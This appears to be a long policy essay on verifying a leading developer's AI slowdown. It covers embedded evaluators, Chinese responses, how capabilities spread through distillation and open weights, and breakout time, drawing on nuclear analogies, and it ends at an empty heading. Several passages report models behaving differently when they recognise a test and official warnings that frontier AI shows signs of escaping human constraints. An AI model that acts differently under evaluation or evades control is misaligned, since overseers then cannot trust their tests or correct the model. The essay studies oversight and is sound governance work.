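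Dodge and Hochberg think verification is almost impossible against a hostile government. They argue that the same model can draft a legal brief or a phishing campaign, which leaves an inspector nothing to count, and that nobody can inspect or cap computing time, trained models, talent or electricity. They say Claude largely wrote this section of their article, with their editing. They are right that one model can do both tasks, and this rules out checking how people use AI. The rest of the argument goes too far, because outsiders can estimate a country's electricity supply and number of chips fairly well. Dodge and Hochberg also want the United States to deny China advanced chips, including some it already has, which would require tracking chips much as an inspector would.

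In *The Framework Transfers, the Leverage Doesn’t*, Amir (2026) accepts that serious advocates want only a conditional slowdown among the few developers at the frontier, but expects it to fail as soon as one side suspects the other of cheating. He argues that a warhead programme needs rare materials and visible facilities, whereas "you cannot inspect a model the way you inspect a reactor." He prefers rules that benefit each side whatever the other does, such as requiring a person to authorise any use of lethal force. The contrast with nuclear weapons is less sharp than he suggests, because the computing behind the largest models is concentrated in very visible facilities. But it does hold for the research that makes those facilities more productive, which is hard to inspect.

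Hardware checks therefore work better for some kinds of slowdown than for others. They could confirm that a country was not building new data centres or, with inspectors inside, that it was not doing very large training runs. They would be much less useful for confirming a cap on research compute, because a company might run thousands of small experiments and label some of them as safety work. They also require the cooperation of the country being checked. A country that slowed alone could invite inspectors to its own data centres, as Gorbachev invited the seismologists, but its rival would not have to do the same.

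### What embedded evaluators can certify

The main tool so far for making a company's promises believable is the embedded evaluator, an outsider who works inside the company with roughly an employee's access. Amodei calls such evaluators the key to making any promise about pacing verifiable and compares them to the supervisors that regulators sometimes place inside banks. The evaluators would check whether a company follows its own safety rules, report incidents, and examine both its finished models and how it trains them.

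Testing only the finished model would miss a lot. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives three reasons. Some of the worst risks may arise while a company is using a model internally, long before its release. Many also depend on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every use. And a model may behave differently when it recognises a test. Apollo, which evaluates models for deception, says a test just before release could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which happened much earlier in development. Apollo also hopes to do this kind of work itself, so it would benefit from demand for it.

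METR had already tried a limited version of this. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models and to the unedited text in which those models reason before answering. METR stated in the report that, except where noted, it had not left out anything important to its conclusions at a company's request. Readers can then tell whether something important is missing, even if they cannot see what it is.

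Anthropic began its fuller arrangement with METR in October. Six METR employees have company equipment, desks in Anthropic's offices and access to internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), but Anthropic can require them to withhold certain sensitive findings. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says METR will publish the results of its risk assessments, and that evaluators should not own shares in the company they assess or depend on it for money.

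OpenAI has not gone as far. On 12 September Sam Altman promised to match Anthropic's pledge, and on 16 November the company signed agreements with four outside assessors, including METR and Apollo. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, praises the choice of assessors and notes that OpenAI signed the agreements voluntarily. But he says they give the assessors less access than employees have, and he worries that the company is backing away from Altman's stronger promise.

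Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that a company make specific claims about safety, and that evaluators try to verify or disprove each one and report publicly. This would suit a slowdown well. Someone with access to the company's logs could check the claim "We used no new model for capabilities research during its first 14 days," but not a vague one like "We are being careful." The evaluators could confirm the first claim without publishing anything about how the model works.

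Six people cannot watch every experiment at a company with thousands of employees and many AI agents, so they would need to see the right records, which the company itself keeps. They could check for gaps and question staff, and the company would risk a scandal if someone exposed a false record. But they could not confirm that a competitor was also waiting, or guarantee what the company would do next year.

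Evaluators can also convince some audiences more easily than others. An American regulator or a rival company in San Francisco could reasonably trust METR, an American nonprofit that has worked with several developers. A Chinese official has less reason to trust it, because it is American and an American company can partly censor its reports. Anthropic gives compute and training details as examples of information that may be too commercially sensitive to publish, but a foreign government that doubted a slowdown would want to see those details.

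The seismologists in Kazakhstan were more persuasive because they came from the rival's country and brought their own instruments. The AI equivalent would be Chinese evaluators working inside Anthropic. That is very unlikely, because they could learn how to build better models while checking the company's pace. By contrast, a seismograph near a test site reveals very little about how to make a bomb. Inspectors could reduce the problem by checking only chip counts, power use and the size of training runs, but they would then miss the small-scale research that matters most for recursive self-improvement.

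### How China has read American calls to slow

Beijing's first public reaction was hostile. On 14 September, two days after Amodei published his essay, the Foreign Ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said that "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only hamper global AI governance. TechRadar reported that Beijing also said the calls to slow down came from a "Cold War playbook".

*US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, quoted Chinese experts who thought that American companies calling for a slowdown and American officials rejecting one had the same aim, to hold China back. One of them, the telecoms analyst Ma Jihua, predicted that no company would really slow down: "They all want others to slow down while they keep running." Qi also pointed out that Amodei had asked in his essay for tighter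 controls on chip exports to China and a crackdown on Chinese companies that train models on the outputs of American ones. A Chinese reader could reasonably see the essay as a plan for keeping the American lead, which Amodei openly says is one of his aims.

The articles are propaganda, and the experts Qi quoted may not reflect what Chinese leaders say in private. But some of the suspicion was about missing evidence, which American companies could help supply. Around the beginning of September, a post from the state broadcaster CCTV had set out two conditions for talks on AI. The first was to separate genuine security threats from technological competition. The second was that the United States prove its rules also bind its own companies, by investigating them, publishing the rules and submitting the companies to outside audits. The Center for American Progress, which quotes the post, thinks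 the second condition sounds defiant but is mostly met already. American officials had restricted models from Anthropic and OpenAI while leaving Chinese open-weight models alone, and an Illinois law will require audits from 2028. But the federal rules were still secret, which made them weaker proof.

China has its own reasons to worry about losing control of AI. The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) reported that Chinese policymakers had been preparing for some of the same risks Anthropic's researchers describe. Thorbecke's *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?* (2026) reports that a new version of Beijing's AI safety framework warns that AI may start to accelerate itself. The Center for American Progress suspects that the Communist Party fears a rushed American model more than anything made by Chinese companies, which the Party thinks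 it can control. If so, Beijing would benefit from an American slowdown even without joining it, and would want to know whether the slowdown was real.

The strongest official warning came on 16 November in Qiushi. Qing Yuan (2026), in *How to Respond to the Practical Challenges of Global AI Governance*, wrote that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints. The essay warns that in an intelligence explosion, AI might develop goals humans don't expect and could even threaten human survival. It adds that no country can manage such risks alone. Qiushi's website republished the warning on 27 November. In *Trump on superintelligence*, jacquesthibs (2026) reports that Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, called it the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative outlet.

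Qing Yuan calls for shared safety technology, warning systems and red lines, along with room for industry to experiment, but does not ask anyone to slow down. The essay blames falling trust on unnamed countries that impose export controls and form exclusive clubs, and proposes that cooperation begin with less sensitive subjects such as climate warnings and disaster relief. Some readers take it as the journal's own view rather than a change in policy. Meanwhile, some Chinese developers are moving towards what Amodei wants to limit. Zhipu, one of the country's leading AI companies, wants its next model to be "fully self-training", according to jacquesthibs.

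### The incident channel

After a summit in Washington between Trump and Xi Jinping in September, both governments said they would set up a communication channel for AI incidents and hold another round of talks on risks and benefits in November. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes nearly identical wording from each side, except that the White House wrote "super intelligence" where the Chinese government wrote "AI". Wu's *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026) notes that China's one-page statement gave few details.

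A hotline is useful after something has gone wrong. If a swarm of AI agents from one country attacked a bank in the other, officials could explain that nobody had ordered the attack, which might prevent retaliation. One side could also use the hotline to say it had paused development, but the hotline would not help the other side check. Officials who disbelieve a public announcement have little reason to believe the same claim made privately, unless evidence comes with it.

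Trump also made a US slowdown seem less likely. On the day China confirmed the agreement, he told reporters that the country "is not going to be putting on brakes", according to ChinaTechNews' *Trump rejects combining US-China AI efforts* (2026). He added that he would rather not work with China on AI because America was "leading by a lot". After meeting Xi again in November, he said they had agreed on "joint guardrails", though jacquesthibs found that China's short account of the meeting added little detail. Chinese officials judging American intentions would probably give more weight to the president than to the head of Anthropic.

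### Has the leader's restraint worked as a signal?

China has had little restraint to respond to so far. Its harshest public replies came in September, when Amodei had promised only to admit evaluators and had asked others to help limit the pace. Those replies show that Beijing sees a call for everyone to slow down as self-serving when it comes from the leading company. We still don't know how Beijing would react if the United States slowed down on its own. Ma's accusation would then be harder to sustain, because a leader that slows alone gives its rivals a chance to catch up, but it would still be somewhat plausible if the United States tightened its chip controls at the same time.

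A step is stronger evidence of a sincere slowdown when an insincere company would be less likely to take it. Suppose Chinese officials think there is a 20% chance that an American slowdown is sincere. They then see a small step that a sincere company would take 90% of the time and an insincere one 60% of the time. Their estimate should rise only to 27%, since 0.18 ÷ (0.18 + 0.48) is about 0.27. If an insincere company would take the step only 5% of the time, their estimate should rise to 82%. These percentages are invented, but by the same reasoning, a short training delay that might have happened anyway is weak evidence, while moving most research chips to customers under outside inspection would be strong evidence.

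Even strong evidence of sincerity may not persuade a rival to follow. Chinese leaders could believe that the Americans had stopped and decide to take advantage of it. In the Soviet case, the Americans could see the halt but still thought it was a trick.

Evidence that AI is dangerous may persuade a rival more easily than evidence that a company has slowed down. Xi urged countries to keep AI under human control on 17 July, two months before Amodei's essay, and the commentary on Qiushi's website a week later was about the Hugging Face attack. The November essay does not credit American companies for slowing down. This order of events cannot prove what changed minds in Beijing, but it fits the advice of Helen Toner, who heads a technology research centre at Georgetown University. She argues that Americans can influence China by honestly showing what they observe and what they are doing about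 it. The Center for American Progress wanted American officials to open the September talks with a technical briefing on the attack and let the Chinese side ask questions. Unlike satellite photographs of a data centre, such a briefing would show China why an American company might slow down for its own safety.

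## How fast do AI methods and models spread compared with nuclear secrets?

American officials who brief Beijing on a dangerous model have to decide how much to reveal, because the details might help Chinese developers build one like it. Whatever a leading company publishes, sells or fails to guard might help its rivals in the same way. Slowing the leader down may achieve little if rivals soon have everything it has, but it may slow them too if they depend on the leader for new ideas.

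### Why a bomb design was not enough

The US Atomic Energy Act of 1946 created a category called restricted data, which covered all information about making atomic weapons, or about producing or using fissile material (the uranium or plutonium that sustains a chain reaction), unless the government chose to release it. The law applied no matter who had the idea, so a private scientist's calculation could be secret as soon as they wrote it down. Anyone who passed restricted data to others to harm the United States could face the death penalty. The act even barred the government from sharing this information with Britain, whose scientists had helped build the wartime bomb.

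Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist in the British team at Los Alamos, where the bomb was designed, gave Soviet agents a detailed description of the plutonium weapon in 1945. Soviet scientists tested a close copy on 29 August 1949, when the CIA still thought mid-1953 was the most likely date for the first Soviet test. Historians usually estimate that spying sped up the Soviet bomb by a year or two.

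Fuchs could not supply the plutonium. To make it, the Soviet Union needed uranium mines, a reactor and a separation plant, and its first production reactor started only in June 1948. American spending shows that the main difficulty was producing the material. The Manhattan Project cost roughly $1.9 billion through 1945, with more than 80% spent on plants to produce enriched uranium and plutonium and about 4% on Los Alamos, which designed the bomb. British scientists went home knowing how the bomb worked, but Britain had to build its own reactors and did not test a weapon until October 1952. South Africa had a design and test shafts by 1977 but lacked enough enriched uranium for a bomb until 1979.

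In the 1960s the Livermore weapons laboratory tested how much protection a secret design gave by asking three young physicists with no weapons experience to design a bomb from public sources. They produced a credible design for a plutonium weapon in about three years. A government that gave up the bomb could still expect its neighbours to need years of work and large plants to build one, however much their physicists knew.

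### How AI spreads

Makrehchi contrasts fission, which requires rare materials and complex infrastructure, with AI models, which spread cheaply once someone releases the weights. This is true of finished models, but a follower who acquires AI in other ways has much more work to do.

Published papers spread AI methods. Google researchers described the transformer, the design behind nearly all leading language models, in a 2017 paper. Readers still had to find chips, data and engineers, and work out many details by trial and error. Companies trying to catch up also publish. In his testimony to Congress, *Competing AI strategies for the US and China*, Chan (2026) described how the Chinese company DeepSeek found a cheaper way for models to handle long texts, which other Chinese laboratories then adopted. He also said that American companies had become less willing to share their best research.

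A developer that releases a model's weights gives others the finished model, so they need only enough hardware to run it. Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI announced in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. At half a byte each, they would take up 1.4 terabytes, which fits on a portable drive. Holding them in memory would require at least ten of Nvidia's H200 chips, compared with the thousands of chips needed to train a leading model. The download does not include the training data or methods, so users can adapt the model more easily than they can build a better one. Smaller models need even less hardware. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found in 2025 that the best open models able to run on a home graphics card trailed the frontier by a year or less.

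The nuclear equivalent of releasing a model's weights would be handing out finished bombs, because users get a working model that the developer cannot take back. According to the British government's AI Security Institute in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026), users can strip out the safeguards and run copies where nobody can monitor them.

Distillation means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one, so that it picks up some of the stronger model's abilities. The follower needs a reasonably good model of its own, chips for training and access to the stronger model, so it cannot distil a model that the developer keeps entirely private. Chan reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have all documented large distillation campaigns, some run through networks of accounts that hid who was behind them. White House science adviser Michael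 Kratsios accused Moonshot of distilling an Anthropic model, according to The Decoder.

AI staff who change employers take know-how that papers leave out, such as which promising ideas failed, though the new employer still has to supply the chips and much of the team. The sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi argued in 1995 that nuclear weapons design also relied on such unwritten knowledge. But weapons designers worked for a few governments under security rules, while an AI researcher in California can move to a nearby competitor.

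Theft can spread either methods or a finished model. Copying a model's weights leaves the original in place, so the owner may not notice, whereas stolen plutonium is missing from the store. Stolen designs are less complete than a stolen model. In 2024 US prosecutors charged Linwei Ding, a Google engineer, with copying confidential files about the company's AI chips and data centres. Anyone who received those files would still have had to get the chips made.

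Just knowing that something works can help others to build it. Stalin ordered a crash programme to build an atomic bomb two weeks after Hiroshima. In September 2024 OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, and hid their full reasoning from users. DeepSeek released a comparable model, R1, 130 days later. It had to devise its own training method, but it knew that the approach was worth the money. The approach was a major advance, and Epoch AI found that the frontier on its index of model capability then rose by 14 points a year, compared with 6 for models without reasoning.

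### How far behind the followers are

A lead is the time a follower would need to reach the leader's present capability. Most published figures instead measure how long ago the leader had the follower's present capability, which is easier to determine. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) measures the time between an open-weight model's release and the earliest date when a closed model had scored at least as well. In June 2026, GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, scored 51 on an index from the testing company Artificial Analysis, matching a score GPT-5.4 had reached 3.4 months earlier. But Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 already had 60, and we can't tell from the 3.4-month gap when Z.ai would reach that score.

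The newest comparison of this kind is Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026). On 3 December he put Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro 93 days behind the proprietary frontier and Amazon's Ergo, an American open-weight model, 177 days behind.

Other measures combine many tests statistically. CAISI (2026), the US government's AI testing centre, gives each model an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ. It assumes that the model solves the task with probability 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(θ − δ)), so a model has an even chance when the task's difficulty equals its ability. CAISI then finds the values that best fit the results of 35 models on 16 benchmarks, giving equal weight to five subjects. Epoch AI's index works similarly. Because the method accounts for task difficulty, it can compare models that were not all tested on the same benchmarks.

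CAISI found DeepSeek V4 Pro about 8 months behind the best American models in spring 2026. On DeepSeek's own tests, it was only about 2 months behind. CAISI chose its tests before seeing the results and included some private ones that developers could not have trained for. On a well-known public science exam, V4 got 90% and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 got 96%. On CAISI's private programming test, V4 got 44% and GPT-5.5 got 78%.

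The choice of index makes a similar difference to the estimated gap. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the blogger scaling01 (2026) placed Kimi K3 1.2 to 1.6 months behind the US frontier on the Artificial Analysis index, which gives 58% of its weight to agents and short coding tasks. On Epoch's broader index, the gap was 4.4 to 5.3 months.

| Measured by | What it compares | Gap | Basis |
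|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Open-weight and closed models, January to May 2026 | 4 months on average | Broad index |
| Epoch AI | The same, October 2026 | 6 to 7 months | Hacking tests |
| UK AISI | The same, July 2026 | 4 to 7 months | Short hacking tasks and simulated networks |
| Raschka | Kimi K3.1 Pro and closed models, December 2026 | 93 days | Earlier frontier scores |
| Epoch AI | Chinese and American models since 2023 | 7 months on average, range 4 to 14 | Broad index |
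| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro and American models, spring 2026 | 8 months | Five subjects, some private tests |
| scaling01 | Kimi K3 and American models, July 2026 | 1.2 to 1.6 months | Mostly agents and coding |
| scaling01 | The same | 4.4 to 5.3 months | Broad index |

Some headline figures give the gap between models in test scores rather than in time. Caixin Global (2026), citing Stanford University's AI Index, reported that only 2.7% separated the top American and Chinese models. A small gap in scores can take months to close if the remaining questions are hard.

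The gap also looks smaller when measured by how long ago the leader passed the follower's current level than by how long the follower will take to reach the leader's. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6 on Epoch's index in April 2026, five months after Google's Gemini 3 Pro had passed that level. Three days after K2.6 came out, OpenAI released GPT-5.5 Pro, which scored 159.4. A follower improving by 14 points a year would need between six and seven months to close that gap. scaling01 projected that Chinese models would take about 11 months to match the stronger Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April, based on China's overall trend, or nearly 9 months based on the trends of its two fastest companies.

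Unreleased models add to closed models' lead over open ones. Anthropic's staff had a version of Mythos Preview six weeks before the company announced it. Closed models also tend to be more robust than open models with similar benchmark scores, according to *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026), from the newsletter Interconnects.

How China compares with the United States in AI depends heavily on the skill being tested. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that the Chinese model Kimi K3 beat the best American models at designing web pages, which challenged estimates that China was 6 to 12 months behind. A week later, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reported results from British and American government testers, who gave models 41 flaws from the software that runs code in the Chrome browser. Kimi K3 never managed to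 run code of its own choosing on the target, while the best models did so in 20 cases on average. Across a broad range of skills, an American lead of roughly six months to a year fits the evidence better than parity or a gap of several years.

### The falling price of a given capability

Capabilities also spread because they get cheaper to use. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026), a summary of Epoch AI research, estimates that the cost of a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year, based on the cheapest way to reach fixed scores on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games such as chess. In January 2025, answering PhD-level science questions with 75% accuracy cost about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, it cost 0.04 cents.

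The price of achieving a given test score falls fastest just after a model first reaches it, by about 75-fold a year, and the decline slows to about 4.7-fold a year two years later. Roodman and Bye suggest that developers charge extra for a new ability until competitors catch up. *The Price of Progress* (2025) found a slower fall of 5- to 10-fold a year. One reader of the Epoch article objected that some of the drop may come from investors subsidising customers. Test scores also leave out the cost of checking an AI's work.

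These prices are for using a model rather than building one, so they matter most for misuse by people who could never train a frontier model. In October 2026 Epoch AI reported in *Open-weight models* that GLM-5.3 could turn security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the update, at roughly $1,000 each. If that price fell 13-fold a year, an attack would cost about $77 after one year and $6 after two. The market price of uranium enrichment has not fallen like this, and was higher in 2025 than in 2005.

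### Does this make restraint futile?

Abilities that are already in open models would largely remain available if the United States slowed down. A slowdown would not remove GLM-5.3 from anyone's computer or stop it from getting cheaper to run. South Africa's disarmament was different because dismantling its bombs eliminated them.

The futility argument is much weaker for abilities that no model has yet, because there is nothing to download, distil or steal. A few months' delay before others catch up can also be valuable. UK AISI describes the gap in hacking ability as preparation time, when defenders can use the strongest closed models to fix flaws before attackers have similar tools without safeguards. But if followers kept advancing at full speed, they would eventually build the missing abilities themselves, so the futility argument depends on what they could do without a leader to follow.

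Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist who advised Kissinger, thought that the US biological weapons programme was pioneering a technology that many other states could copy fairly easily. In his view, a country that already had nuclear weapons was helping to create new threats to itself by continuing this research. On this argument, the leading country should stop because its work spreads. That may have been right about poorer states, but the Soviet Union had its own scientists and expanded its programme after the United States quit.

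### Would a slower leader slow its followers?

Sweden's decision not to build a bomb did not slow any other country's programme, because nobody was learning from Swedish weapons research. Frontier AI might be different. In the 2026 newsletter post *America First*, mtslive points out that some people who warn that China might overtake a slower United States also argue that Chinese companies have progressed by copying American models. If they are right about the copying, a slower United States could slow the whole field without a treaty.

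In a simple model, slowing the leader also slows a follower, in proportion to how much the follower copies. Let d be the share of the follower's progress that comes from the leader's new work, and suppose the leader slows to a fraction s of its old speed. The follower then moves at 1 − d(1 − s) of its own old speed. If the leader halves its speed, a follower with d = 0.2 still moves at 90% of its old speed, while one with d = 0.8 drops to 60%. The follower would slow down only after a delay, because it could keep learning from models and papers already released.

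There is good evidence that followers depend on leaders to some degree. Epoch AI estimates that training Kimi K2.5 took 5.8 × 10²⁴ operations, less than a tenth of its speculative figure for GPT-5. Kimi K2.5 was released less than six months after GPT-5 and scored within two points of it. Its developer, Moonshot, may have saved effort by copying, but general improvements in training would also have helped. According to scaling01, leading Chinese companies have improved faster than American ones on the Artificial Analysis index since the autumn of 2025, despite having less computing power, less data and weaker models. Distillation could explain this, but so could the greater ease of following a known path or a focus on skills that the index measures.

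Chan argues that distillation can improve a model only to a limited extent and does not fully explain Chinese progress. Chinese researchers publish original work that American researchers recognise, and mtslive accepts that some of their techniques are now central to American models. So American developers also depend on Chinese developers, though probably less than Chinese developers depend on them.

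How much a follower copies is also a poor guide to what it could do alone. Yuli Khariton, who led the design of the first Soviet bomb, wrote in 1993 that his team had a better design of its own by 1949. The team tested a copy of the American bomb first because the American design was known to work. In 1951 it successfully tested its own bomb, which weighed half as much and was about twice as powerful. An American halt in 1949 would have slowed Soviet designers much less than one would expect from the close match between the two countries' first bombs.

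For AI, mtslive wants a measure of how much of each foreign release derives from the public capabilities of American models. Researchers could estimate part of this by training two copies of the same open model, one with a leading model's outputs and one without, and comparing the results. The comparison would measure the effect of distillation but not the value of papers, former staff or knowing which approaches work.

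A better test would be to see what happens when followers lose access to the leading models. American companies now share information about distillation campaigns to block them. If they succeeded and Chinese progress then slowed while chip supplies stayed the same, the size of the slowdown would indicate how much distillation had contributed. Anthropic withdrew its two best models in June 2026, but too briefly to test this, and OpenAI's models stayed on sale.

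Open-weight models trail by about four months overall but by six or seven in hacking, where American developers block many requests. According to The Decoder, Kimi K3's poor hacking results support the distillation charge. A model trained on another's answers would be weak where the other refuses to answer. But Moonshot might just have put less effort into training it to hack, so the results are suggestive but far from proof.

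On present evidence, Chinese companies probably depend on American ones enough that an American slowdown would slow them noticeably, but not enough that it would stop them. People who only download models depend entirely on others to train them and release the weights. That supply is uncertain. Interconnects expected Chinese open-weight laboratories to run into funding trouble as early as the second half of 2026, leading to weaker models three to nine months later.

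### Should a restrained developer publish less?

A company that slows its research but keeps publishing its methods and selling unlimited access makes it easy for followers to catch up. If it withholds new models while developing them at full speed, followers have less to copy, but the danger inside the company keeps growing. mtslive presents this second approach as a way to preserve the American lead, since a company can release less without slowing its internal progress much. This approach would not satisfy someone who worries mainly about AI improving itself inside a laboratory.

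Early nuclear research offers some evidence that secrecy can work. In 1940 Leó Szilárd persuaded Enrico Fermi not to publish a measurement showing that pure graphite was suitable for a reactor. German physicists, misled by their own measurement of graphite, turned to heavy water, which was scarce. But secrecy can also be noticed. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov saw that American and British journals had stopped printing papers on fission, concluded that the two countries were working on a bomb, and wrote to Stalin. A similar silence would reveal less in AI, because leading American companies already keep most of their best methods secret.

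A restrained developer should withhold weights and methods that mainly improve capability, and watch for customers who collect outputs in bulk. It should still publish its safety research, incident reports and evidence of its pace, which help others avoid accidents and let rivals see that it has slowed down. Discoveries that improve both capability and safety are harder to handle. A company could first share those with evaluators and a few other developers, although each extra recipient makes a leak more likely.

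Withholding papers and weights has drawbacks for everyone else. UK AISI uses open weights for some of its safety research, and customers value models that a provider cannot change or switch off. If only one developer withheld them, the effect would also be limited, because Chinese companies publish both and would keep learning from one another.

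## How quickly could restraint be reversed, or a lead be lost?

A leader that slows down while its rivals keep learning gradually loses its lead. It can limit the loss if it speeds up again in time, and whether it can do so depends on how much capacity it kept when it slowed. South Africa is the best test case because it is the only country that has built nuclear weapons and then given them all up.

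### What South Africa destroyed and what it kept

F. W. de Klerk became president in September 1989, soon after a ceasefire in South Africa's war in Angola. Stumpf (1995), who chaired the committee in charge of the dismantling, explained in a lecture that without an outside threat the weapons were unnecessary and could become a liability. The plant that enriched uranium for the bombs closed on 1 February 1990. On 26 February de Klerk ordered officials in writing to dismantle the six finished bombs and an incomplete seventh.

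Armscor, the South African state arms company that held the bombs, returned the last of their uranium to the country's Atomic Energy Corporation on the night of 5 September 1991. Ten days later South Africa agreed to let the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspect all its nuclear material.

Accounts differ on what happened to the non-uranium parts of the bombs. Stumpf says the dismantling was essentially complete by the end of June 1991. In *A Technical Retrospective of the Former South African Nuclear Weapon Programme*, Kelley (2020) writes that officials kept the weapons intact, without their uranium, until 1993 in case they wanted to restart the programme. Kelley is an American weapons engineer who examined the designs for the IAEA in 1993. If he is right, South Africa spent more than a year as a member of the Non-Proliferation Treaty with bombs that lacked only their uranium,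 which was about 15 kilometres away. It would still have had to cast and machine the uranium again without the inspectors noticing.

De Klerk revealed South Africa's nuclear weapons programme on 24 March 1993, a day after officials finished destroying most of its secret documents. According to the IAEA's *The Denuclearization of Africa* (1993), the agency's inspectors would then count a part as destroyed if, for example, rebuilding it from the remains would be no faster or cheaper than starting again. They applied the same standard to two shafts that South Africa had dug in the Kalahari desert for nuclear tests, and in July 1993 workers filled these with sand and reinforced concrete.

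The engineers had been less thorough with the weapons. Kelley found that they had cut up the gun barrels but kept the pieces, which could have served as models for new ones. They had put some other metal parts in storage, and had paid little attention to computer programs or to the Atomic Energy Corporation's records. An independent auditor checked that all the uranium was returned, but not what happened to the other parts.

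The machine tools from South Africa's weapons program went to commercial work. Half the staff of Advena, a new laboratory for more advanced weapons, lost their jobs in 1991, and the best-qualified people hurried to find new ones. One of the weapons sites was making magnets suitable for enrichment machines in 1993, and Kelley suspects it may have helped the smuggling network of the Pakistani metallurgist A. Q. Khan. That year South Africa made it a crime for its citizens to help develop weapons of mass destruction.

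South Africa also kept the uranium. More than 20 years later, about 485 pounds (220 kilograms) of it, enough for half a dozen bombs, was still in a former silver vault near Pretoria, according to the Center for Public Integrity's *Nuclear Waste* (2015). Creamer Media's *South Africa still owns highly enriched uranium, report says* reported that a government minister had confirmed the country still had a stockpile. The Institute for Security Studies' *Why is Pretoria so jealously guarding its fissile material?* observes that this gives South Africa a theoretical ability to make nuclear weapons again. Stumpf estimated that the whole weapons programme had cost only about $200 million over ten years, so a second one could be affordable.

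South Africa's restraint has lasted for more than 30 years, even though the country kept its bomb uranium, the hardest ingredient to make. The threat that had justified the bombs was gone, a new government took over in 1994, and inspectors could check the uranium. They made a special tour of the old weapons sites in 2004, but the IAEA did not formally conclude until 2010 that all the country's nuclear material was in peaceful use. An AI company that slows down would still have commercial reasons to speed up again, and competition from its rivals would add to them.

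### How officials measured Iran's breakout time

Nuclear latency is the ability of a country without nuclear weapons to build them fairly quickly. Sweden had it in 1968 and Japan has it now, with more than 8 tonnes of separated plutonium on its territory. Breakout time is the time an actor needs to go from restraint to having the restricted capability.

For the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran, American officials used a narrower definition, the time Iran would need to produce enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb. They estimated this at two or three months before the agreement and at least a year under it.

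The estimate depended mainly on how many centrifuges, the spinning machines that enrich uranium, Iran could run. One bomb takes about 28 kilograms of uranium enriched to 90%, and producing that from natural uranium takes about 5,400 separative work units, the standard measure of enrichment effort. Iran was allowed to keep a small stock of slightly enriched uranium, which would have saved it about 900 units. The 5,060 old centrifuges it was allowed to use could each do roughly 0.9 units a year, or about 4,550 in total, so the remaining 4,500 units would have taken about a year. This simple calculation leaves out the centrifuges that Iran had put in storage and might have reinstalled.

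Iran would then have needed more time to turn the uranium into a working bomb. But enrichment was the part inspectors could watch. They expected to notice a breakout within weeks, which would have left other governments most of a year to respond. The United States left the agreement in 2018, and Iran later expanded its enrichment far beyond the limits. By July 2024, the US secretary of state, Antony Blinken, put Iran's breakout time at one or two weeks.

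### How soon could an AI developer resume?

An AI developer that pauses gives up much less than South Africa did.

| What a builder needs | South Africa after 1993 | An AI developer during a pause |
|---|---|---|
| Finished products | No bombs | All its existing models |
| Scarce inputs | Weapons uranium, under inspection | Its chips, now serving customers |
| Records | Mostly destroyed | All its code, data and past results |
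| Skilled people | Laid off or in other work | In safety and product teams |
| Production sites | Closed or converted | Data centres in daily use |

The last column describes the kind of pause that Irving recommends. A company moves its researchers to alignment and product work instead of dismissing them, and resumes training if nobody else stops. Those researchers could return to their old jobs within days. OpenAI and Anthropic paused training after the attacks of July 2026 and had largely resumed by September.

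Training the next model would probably be the slowest step. A 100-day run plus a few weeks of testing would mean a breakout time of about four months, a little longer than Iran's before the agreement. A company with a half-trained model in storage would need less time, just as Iran could have started from its slightly enriched uranium.

AI breakout time would shrink during a pause if the developer kept buying chips. With twice as many chips, the developer could in principle finish a 100-day training run in 50 days, though engineers find it hard to keep that many chips busy on one job. The Iran agreement limited the number of centrifuges because having more would have shortened breakout time, but a pause on training alone would not limit the number of chips.

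### Cheap to try, hard to believe

Restraint is less risky to try if it can be reversed quickly. A government that isn't sure how dangerous AI is could order a three-month pause, study the newest models, and start again if it found nothing alarming. It would lose some progress and some of its lead, but it would still have the means to build AI.

But a rival knows this too, and has less reason to trust a promise that the leader could break within weeks. In 1961 the Soviet Union ended its first moratorium on nuclear testing with two days' notice, then carried out more than 50 tests in about two months, including the largest ever. It had clearly prepared while the halt was still in force. The United States took until April 1962 to resume testing in the atmosphere. When it ratified a treaty in 1963 banning such tests, its military chiefs insisted on staying ready to resume them. A government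 that sees another country pause AI might likewise keep its own laboratories ready to resume work, or not slow down at all.

A developer could make its promise more believable by lengthening its own breakout time, for example by renting most of its research chips to outside customers on long contracts, so that taking them back would be expensive and public. But this would also slow its response if a rival raced ahead. A leader that stops completely with a six-month lead, and needs four months to produce a stronger model, has to restart within two months to avoid being overtaken. If news of its rival's progress takes a month to arrive, it has to decide whether to restart knowing only what the rival had done in the first month.

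### Would a pause end in a rush or a slump?

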